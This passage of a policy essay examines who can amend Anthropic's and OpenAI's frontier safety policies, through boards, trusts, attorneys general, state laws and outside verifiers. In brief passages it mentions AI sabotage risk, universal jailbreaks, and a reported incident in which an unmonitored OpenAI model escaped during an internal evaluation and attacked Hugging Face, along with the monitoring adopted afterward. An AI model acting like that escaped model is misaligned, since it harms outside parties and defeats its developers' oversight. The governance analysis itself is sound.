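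Critics objected that Anthropic had not disclosed the terms. A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed to a provision that lets the company and some large, long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement, but said the provision's meaning was unclear. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that the corporate charter strongly protected the trust against changes to the charter, but not necessarily against changes to the trust agreement. loops reached a similar conclusion about the charter in force in October 2026. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so any way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

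The listing kept the trust's right to elect most of the board but gave the founders control of most other votes. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic also created a class of stock that gives its other employees a vote on a limited set of matters.

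In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, insiders can overrule the outsiders who oversee them. This has some advantages over an override by investors, because employees who joined Anthropic for its mission might well defend the trust against commercial pressure. But many also own shares, and in a dispute between the trust and management they would be judging their own employer.

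The filing also covers what happens if the trust's stock ceases to exist. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Anthropic said such provisions preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But a general duty to balance profit with the public benefit would leave the directors far more discretion than a trust that could remove them.

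### Version 2.2 and the threat from insiders

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security rule in AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The rule had an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, which Anthropic widened to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic had to apply the rule when it activated ASL-3 for the first time, for its model Claude Opus 4.

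Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote and gave separate reasons for the two dangers the standard addressed. For biological and chemical weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. For automated AI research, it worried mainly that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which does not require stealing a model.

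Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, accused Anthropic on the forum LessWrong of quietly weakening the standard at the last minute. The exception covered employees with access to systems that process model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees had that access. Greenblatt argued that the change could be large if the exception covered much of the technical staff. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own staff from stealing a model may also struggle to stop outside hackers, whom the standard still covered. He added that employees can most easily assess their company's security by asking whether they could steal the weights themselves.

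Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks leaves out the possibility that an insider who stole a model could post it online, where any number of people could copy it without safeguards and Anthropic could not take it back. The company may still be right that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the chance is small. The timing is harder to defend, because nothing in the stated reasons depended on events in May 2025. Anthropic could have made the same case months earlier, when nobody would have suspected it of fitting the rule to its existing security. An outside body with the power to approve changes could have asked how many employees the exception covered before agreeing to it.

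### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this promise with a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and a short appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

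The appendix in Anthropic's current version covers three situations. In the first two, Anthropic promises to delay if necessary. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. In the third situation, a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic then promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

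None of these promises to delay applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. This situation may be the most likely, and Anthropic gave it as its reason for abandoning the unilateral promise. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. With gaps that small, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up.

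#### The argument from competition

Anthropic starts from the premise that the danger to the world depends on all developers together, and argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It adds that a developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

The argument has to show that a pause would add more risk elsewhere than it removes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and all other developers' models together carry 5%. Risks this small can simply be added, so if Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 6% to 5%. The pause does harm only if it raises the others' risk by more than one percentage point.

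Whether a pause adds risk elsewhere is an empirical question, and nobody has good measurements of the possible effects. Competitors might take Anthropic's customers and researchers and ignore the safety methods it would have developed. But they might feel less pressure to hurry, or a pause by a leading company might persuade a government to act. The answer also depends on the length of the pause, since a company that stops for six weeks loses much less influence than one that stops for two years.

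The argument is also weak because every developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors can use it. If all of them do, none will pause, even if each would prefer that all of them paused. Anthropic recognizes this collective action problem and writes that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whose safety arguments were adequate. It therefore accepts that outsiders should judge developers, provided that they judge its competitors too.

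#### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, defended it on LessWrong in a personal capacity. He had argued for the change for about a year. He acknowledged that many readers had understood the old policy as an unbreakable promise and that Anthropic bore responsibility for that impression. But he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This weakens the charge that Anthropic broke its word, although the opening lines of version 2.2 made a plain commitment.

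Karnofsky also argued that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. A team that must satisfy a detailed rule written years earlier may spend its time on compliance when other work would reduce more risk. He wanted companies to be able to admit that a rule was mistaken and change it without each revision becoming a scandal. Anthropic gives a related reason in the policy. It calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and instead describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make.

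This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, which do become outdated, but a less convincing one against the promise to pause. Such a promise matters only when it is hard to keep, so its becoming hard to keep does not show that it was badly designed. Karnofsky's point about distortion does apply to the promise in one respect. If crossing a threshold would force a company to stop, its staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the model has not crossed it.

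On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's first threshold for automated AI research, but it reported that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and required more subjective assessments than it liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from models with goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the policy. This could mean that Anthropic had found its thresholds unworkable or, less charitably, that it rewrote them as its models came close to crossing them.

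#### Criticism and Anthropic's conduct since

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, included version 3.0 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. He objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied with his own list, which Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's list included the company's support for California's AI safety law, its strict filtering of biological topics and its decision to delay its model Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had sacrificed a good deal by making these choices.

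In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, which strengthens Amodei's reply. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic may extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay counts against Mowshowitz's conclusion, drawn from the share filing a month earlier, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

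The delay shows that Anthropic is sometimes willing to accept the disadvantages of caution. It does not address Calvin's objection, which was about what the company has promised. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but outsiders have no way to require one.

### Version 3.2 and external review

Version 3.2 is the clearest example of Anthropic giving outsiders more power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) already contained rules on external review of Risk Reports. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to approve the choice of reviewers and the right to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report. It also made regular briefings of the trust a formal requirement. The changelog does not give a reason for these changes.

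Anthropic requires reviewers to have significant experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and to have incentives to be candid. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people involved, including their superiors, may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not live with, or have a family or romantic relationship with, anyone who works there. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

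The timing is less favorable to the external reviewers. They receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The executives have usually approved the report by then. Anthropic intends to work toward completing external review before the board and the trust consider a report, but it has not committed to this. It may also divide the report among several reviewers, so perhaps no outsider will have read all of it.

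Anthropic must conduct a review if the trust requests one, but the review may be private. Otherwise, a review is mandatory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, meaning that the public version omits information important for judging the risk. Any one of the trust, the board, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can determine that a report is significantly redacted. A model counts as highly capable when Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

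A model can cross this threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or AI progress could double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation, in a way that suggests further acceleration. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms would normally be a ninefold increase in a year, a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold increase.

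Anthropic seems to have decided in November 2026 that this part of the policy now applied. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by an AI system, relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The article is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the reports of Anthropic's November filing with the securities regulator. If these reports are correct, significantly redacted reports on a highly capable model now need an external review even if the trust doesn't request one, and two of the conditional promises about delay could also take effect.

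Mowshowitz summarized METR's outside comment on a Risk Report as questioning Anthropic's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Without such comment, readers might have had to accept the conclusion on trust. Anthropic has also agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, but they would have no vote on its policy.

External reviewers have no formal role in amendments either. They can comment afterward, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. That section covers the new thresholds, the rules on redaction and the changes to governance and review. A reviewer could criticize a looser rule, but it would already be in force.

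### Rules in other documents

The amendment clause covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic keeps much of the detail in three other places, and its leaders can change most of it without consulting the trust.

| Document | What it contains | Who can change it | The trust's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Thresholds, procedures, conditional promises | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Consultation |
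| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Goals for security, safeguards and alignment | Anthropic, with no approval procedure in the policy | Receives it |
| Risk Reports | Current safeguards and the case for proceeding | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives them, approves some |
| Compliance framework | Measures to meet legal requirements | Anthropic, with no approval procedure in the policy | None in the policy |

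Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals rather than hard commitments. It promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to meet it. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find them. In October Anthropic compared an automated system with the results of its bounties on biological weapons and concluded that it had met the goal almost three months early. It removed the goal from the roadmap on October 19. This looks like a real achievement, but Anthropic itself set the goal, decided that it had been met and removed it.

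Anthropic has even more freedom to depart from its Risk Reports. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep following the description or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months, so the public may not learn of a weakened safeguard until months after the change. Under the policy, Anthropic should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. That requirement is reasonable, but an outsider would struggle to show that the company had violated it.

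After the move, the policy still sets a minimum standard for protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep them at least as robust as ASL-3, even if the specific measures change. The minimum is weaker for automated AI research. Anthropic promises projects such as logging all critical AI development and searching the records for signs of sabotage, but it does not guarantee that these will keep the risk below any particular level.

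Anthropic created the compliance framework to meet legal requirements, including those of California, which requires large developers to publish their frameworks and explain material changes. Calvin called it a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy and objected that it contained no binding provisions on internal deployment, the use of a model within the company before or without its release. If he is right, the document with legal force omits some of the most dangerous uses, and Anthropic can change the voluntary policy that covers them without a legal duty to explain why.

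There may be a good reason to keep the documents separate. A company that faces penalties for breaking its own rules will write fewer of them, and Anthropic might have cut its voluntary policy to the legal minimum if that policy had also been the document the law requires. A single amendment procedure for all four documents would be impractical, because engineers have to adjust safeguards as attacks change. Anthropic could still require the trust's consent before lowering the level of protection in any of the four, and leave the technical details to its staff.

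### What the trust has advised

The changelog does not report what the trust advised on any of the eight revisions. Neither it nor Anthropic's page of policy updates mentions whether the trustees supported ending the promise to pause, or whether they asked how many employees the exception for insiders covered. Neither record refers to any view the trustees may have published themselves.

The trustees' silence is hard to interpret. They may have agreed with every change, or objected in private and persuaded the board to soften some. The powers in version 3.2 came two months after version 3.0, so the trust may have asked for them in return for its support, but this is speculation. Anthropic may equally have offered them unasked.

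By October 2026 the trust's appointees to Anthropic's board were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Standard reported that Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee. All three have experience of running or overseeing large organizations, but none made his career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Directors with this background may be good at questioning management, but they will probably depend on Anthropic's staff to explain what a new threshold would permit.

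The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the trust's advice or respond to it. Anthropic could add both requirements and still leave the final decision to the board. The trustees could write a short opinion on each new version, redacted where security requires it, and the board could explain any disagreement. Under these rules, readers of version 2.2 would have known whether anyone outside management had examined the exception for insiders before it took effect.

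## OpenAI: a board committee and two attorneys general

OpenAI's chief executive can change the Preparedness Framework without outside consent. OpenAI's board can let a change pass without a vote, whereas Anthropic's board must approve each new version of its policy. Two state attorneys general obtained promises about OpenAI's governance in October 2025 while supervising the reorganization of a charity. The promises mostly concern who oversees the company, not what its safety policy contains.

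### Who may change the framework

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers amendments in three sentences. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The recommendation then goes through the standard process that OpenAI also uses for releasing models, in which the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" to update it. The appendix does not specify who may propose a change, and it does not require OpenAI to publish a draft or ask outsiders for comment.

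The advisory group depends on the executives it advises. The executives appoint its members for one-year terms, decide whether to reappoint them, and choose the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", so the executives can act without it if it stalls. Employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendations on a model's capabilities and safeguards, but the framework gives them no similar right to learn what the group recommended about an amendment.

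The board's Safety and Security Committee can review management's decisions and demand reports. "Where necessary", the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. This power is strong on paper, because the board could dictate the rule, but a change stands if the board does nothing. OpenAI wrote this clause six months before the restructuring, which gave the nonprofit and the company separate boards. The clause does not settle which board may reverse a decision.

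| Body | Who selects it | Power over the framework's text | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Recommends | Recommends |
| Leadership | The board, for the chief executive | Decides | Decides |
| Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Reviews | Can stop a release |
| Board | The nonprofit's board | Can reverse a decision | Can reverse a decision |
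| Attorneys general | Voters in Delaware and California | None in the framework | None in the framework |

OpenAI follows a fuller procedure for changing a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Six named officials and groups, along with executive leadership, may propose changes, and all of them are insiders. OpenAI's lawyers run the process. The company presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days after making them.

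This procedure covers the legal document but not the Preparedness Framework, although the two overlap. The legal document's highest cyberattack tier has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. But only the Preparedness Framework expressly requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could remove that requirement without following the procedure.

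### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 to oversee major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he helped oversee his own decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI reorganized the committee without him, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

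The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can "oversee and review" the development of OpenAI's technology and stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing a statement by Delaware's attorney general. If management loosened a threshold, the committee could block the release of models that relied on the looser threshold.

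But it would have to do so each time, and the looser rule could still govern training and use inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face shows that this gap is serious. OpenAI traced the attack to a combination of models, including one it had not released. The attack happened during an internal evaluation, so a power to stop releases would have come too late to prevent it.

#### Directors as outsiders

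All four members were directors, so under a strict definition none of them was an outsider. Which board they sit on still matters. A member who sits only on the Foundation's board is responsible for a charity, while one who also sits on the company's board helps approve its commercial plans and then judges whether those plans are safe.

Delaware addressed this problem only in part. Under the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board within a year of the restructuring. The second director does not have to join the committee, so the condition guarantees only one member from outside the company's board on a committee of four.

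Even that member is not fully independent of OpenAI's commercial success. At the restructuring, the Foundation held about a quarter of the company, so it gains when the company becomes more valuable. As a charity, it can spend the money on good causes, which is a better motive than personal profit but still a reason to dislike a long delay. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, and nobody outside OpenAI can appoint a director.

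In October 2025, the Inquirer quoted Robert Weissman, a leader of the consumer group Public Citizen, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Public evidence since then has not settled the matter. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents this as the company's own decision to take more time to meet its safety standards. The committee may have pressed for this in private, and if it did, publishing that fact would be the simplest way to answer Weissman.

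### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's parent was a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California. The company wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, after more than a year of review.

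Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two documents. Several concern the governance of safety:

- When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
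- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and can stop a release.
- At least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board.
- OpenAI gives Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Not For Private Gain considers the first of these the most important. If a change to the Preparedness Framework counts as a safety decision, a director cannot support a looser rule merely because it would please investors. But the mission is broad enough that a director could argue that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful developers, and that a strict rule would make it fall behind. The duty also applies to directors, but the framework lets the chief executive delegate the decision to someone who is not a director.

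The coalition's earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. That seems fair for safety policy. The states preserved a nonprofit body that could object to a bad change, but they did not give that body a vote on every change or put anyone from outside OpenAI on it.

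#### Notice and approval

Delaware's right to notice probably does not cover ordinary changes to the Preparedness Framework. A new threshold for cyberattacks, for example, would change the company's safety rules but not its corporate governance. Removing the committee's power to stop releases would be a significant governance change. The attorneys general also meet regularly with the Foundation's board and OpenAI's senior staff, so they may hear about a new threshold anyway, though they can't rely on informal conversations for this.

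Even when OpenAI must give a state notice of a change, the state has no right to approve it. If OpenAI told Delaware that it intended to abolish the committee, the attorney general could object, ask questions or threaten to sue, but OpenAI could go ahead unless a court intervened. Notice is useful mainly because it gives her time to act before the change is hard to reverse.

Neither attorney general appears to have a right to approve changes to the framework. They would also not be an obvious choice for that role, because their offices know charity law and consumer protection but would need outside experts to judge whether a new definition of "Critical" was too lenient.

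#### If OpenAI broke the conditions

California's position is clearer because its attorney general, acting for the people of California, has a signed agreement with the OpenAI nonprofit and its subsidiaries. If OpenAI broke a condition, California could ask a court to enforce it. Delaware's document is a decision not to object, on stated conditions, so its attorney general might have to rely more heavily on her general power to sue when a charity's directors neglect their duties. A court could then order OpenAI to comply, but it would be much less likely to undo the restructuring after investors had relied on it. No court has tested either document in a dispute over safety policy.

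California has since sued OpenAI on other grounds. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta brought claims of public nuisance and unfair competition over the Hugging Face attack (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). California also seeks mandatory monitoring, secure testing and $2,500 for each violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

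The fines may be trivial. Bonta counts 80 known incidents, which would total $200,000 in fines at one violation each, although a court could count violations differently. A court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its tests would matter more, because the company could not end the monitoring by rewriting its framework. But the state would get such an order only after an attack on another company, and only if it won the case.

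### Version 2 and less careful rivals

Version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025, contains the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards after a careless competitor releases a high-risk model. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

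These conditions are better than letting OpenAI weaken its safeguards quietly, because the public would learn of each adjustment and OpenAI could not lower its safeguards to the competitor's level. But OpenAI itself decides whether all the conditions are met, while Anthropic at least needs its trust's approval when it relies mainly on a comparable argument.

OpenAI included the requirement to stay above the competitor to avoid a race to the bottom. It does keep developers from undercutting one another, but it still lets one careless developer pull the others most of the way down to its own level. Suppose OpenAI and four other developers are at 8 on a 0-to-10 scale of strictness, and a sixth releases a model at 2. If all five had this clause and met its other conditions, they could drop to 3.

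The test of overall risk may not prevent this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careless release raises the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 3%. Each of the five companies estimates that weaker safeguards on its own model would add 0.2 percentage points and decides that this is too little to be meaningful, but together they add a full point. Each company applies the test only to its own models, while a body that reviewed the whole industry could see the total.

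Another part of the framework may let OpenAI avoid the public acknowledgment. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A competitor's careless release could therefore count in favor of a launch even if OpenAI never formally adjusted a requirement. The framework does not explain how the two provisions interact.

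The change log lists the clause eleventh of twelve key changes and describes it as an effort to "clarify our focus on marginal risk". The clause loosens the policy, and an outside reviewer with a right to comment on the draft might have asked OpenAI to say so.

OpenAI drew on outside work when it wrote version 2, though it was free to ignore any of it. It cites external consultations but does not name the people it consulted or report their advice. It also modeled its capabilities and safeguards reports on Anthropic's policy and took some of its criteria for choosing risks from Meta's.

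In Version 2, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that models might manipulate people on a large scale. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules were a better way to handle it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unpersuasive. OpenAI has since listed "harmful manipulation" as a risk in the document it wrote for regulators, apparently because of legal requirements. It calls its approach there exploratory and has not set tiers for the risk.

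### The revision announced in August 2026

Axios reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by August 18, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made their urgency clearer.

Version 2 defined the Critical level but set no standard for the safeguards a Critical model would need. Instead, it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by then, or by the end of November.

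OpenAI had only stated an expectation, so it did not break a promise by designating the model first. The order to halt development is the more important provision and the strictest restriction in the policy. In August OpenAI continued some Astra training and testing that met its new security requirements. OpenAI can end the halt by writing standards that it considers adequate, and the policy does not require it to publish them or get outside approval for them.

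OpenAI can also change the effect of a rule by interpreting it, as an earlier dispute shows. Critics claimed in February 2026 that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High cyber capability, without the protections against misaligned behavior that the framework required. According to a July account in Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that those protections applied only "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. The framework uses that phrase in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, because the safeguards respond to the risk beside them, but the critics' reading is at least as natural. OpenAI settled the question in its own favor, and no outside body had the authority to decide it.

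#### What OpenAI has changed so far

Before the attack, OpenAI did not monitor all training and testing that involved tools. The model that escaped was never monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In August OpenAI made monitoring mandatory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

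In November OpenAI described further rules. It now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before release. Even with a joint panel in place, OpenAI could have adopted these measures at once, because they tighten its rules.

However, OpenAI announced these rules in website posts and can drop or weaken them without amending the framework. The safeguards that matter most after the attack therefore have less formal protection than the 2025 text.

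People inside OpenAI appear to have done the work. In July OpenAI promised to take its completed review of the attack to the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. In its November post, OpenAI is less definite about their continuing role, writing that decisions about moving a model to the next stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. OpenAI has not reported what either body recommended about the new framework.

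It is also unclear how much of the team that managed the framework remained. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and spread the team's work across other teams. OpenAI disputed this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If the report is right, OpenAI reorganized its catastrophic-risk specialists just before it began rewriting the policy they had worked on.

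When OpenAI said it intended to involve external organizations, it did not name them or promise to respond to their advice. It has since let assessors from four outside organizations examine its safety work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, the public cannot tell whether the company will keep the requirement to halt development at the Critical level or replace it with the safeguards it has already chosen for Astra.

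## Laws and outside assessors: disclosure without a vote

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules that affect changes to an AI developer's safety policy. The rules require disclosure or audits, but none lets an outsider block a change. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let researchers from four outside organizations work inside the company. The researchers will examine models and tests but have no vote on the Preparedness Framework.

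### What the laws require when a policy changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach, and Illinois adds independent audits.

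The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version of their safety framework, along with a record of what changed and why.

| Rule | Deadline | What the developer provides | Recipient | Can anyone refuse the change? |
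|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 30 days after a material change | New text and justification | The public | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 30 days, from January 2027 | New text and justification | The public | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, plus audits | The public and auditors | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Five business days after the company confirms the change | Unredacted text and changelog | AI Office | No |

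The deadline in California's SB 53 is counted from the date a company changes its policy, so the company can use a looser rule before explaining why it made the change. For example, Anthropic's wider exception for insiders took effect eight days before the company first had to apply the standard. If SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic could have waited another three weeks after that to publish its justification.

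The developer also writes the justification. Zhu compared successive policies and found that companies often left weakened commitments out of their own accounts of a revision. SB 53 requires a reason for the modification but not a list of every edit, so a company could explain the main change well and leave out a smaller one. The developer also makes the first judgment about whether a change is material. California's attorney general could dispute that judgment and seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only after the change.

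A more serious gap is that the duty to justify changes applies only to the document a company uses to comply with the law. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote one that is separate from its voluntary safety policy. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026. But the promise was in the voluntary policy, so the duty did not clearly apply, though Anthropic did explain its decision.

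SB 53 makes it harder to ignore a rule that remains in the legal document. Before SB 53, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now it risks a penalty, which it can avoid by amending the rule first. This is better for the public because an amendment leaves a record and a quiet breach may not, but the penalty also makes the power to amend more valuable to the company.

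Audits have the same limitation. If a developer lengthened its testing interval in July from three months to six, an auditor checking compliance in December would apply the old rule to the first half of the year and the new one to the second.

Unlike the readers of a website, the AI Office sees the unredacted text within days. The AI Act also allows the Commission to demand measures against systemic risk, fine a company or restrict a model, so the Commission could act if a looser policy left a model too dangerous. However, it would be enforcing the company's duties under the Act, and the company would not need permission to amend its framework.

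### Licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would have the government license private organizations to judge AI developers. The government would set an outcome, such as an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and a developer would hire a licensed verifier to examine its practices and decide whether they achieve that outcome. Verifiers could choose their own methods and would compete for clients. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science advances, and that the government can revoke the license of any verifier whose work fails in practice.

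Two California bills would build parts of such a system. SB 813 would create a process for designating organizations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), endorsed both bills on September 9, 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that they had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor.

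The Institute for Law & AI describes SB 813 differently, as a failed bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organization. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the bill, since Lehane's summary does not mention legal protection. That protection matters for policy changes because a company that loosened its policy too far could lose a defense worth billions of dollars after an accident, rather than only a certificate.

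A law Connecticut enacted in 2026 sets up a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Certification by one of these verifiers would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

#### Who chooses the referee

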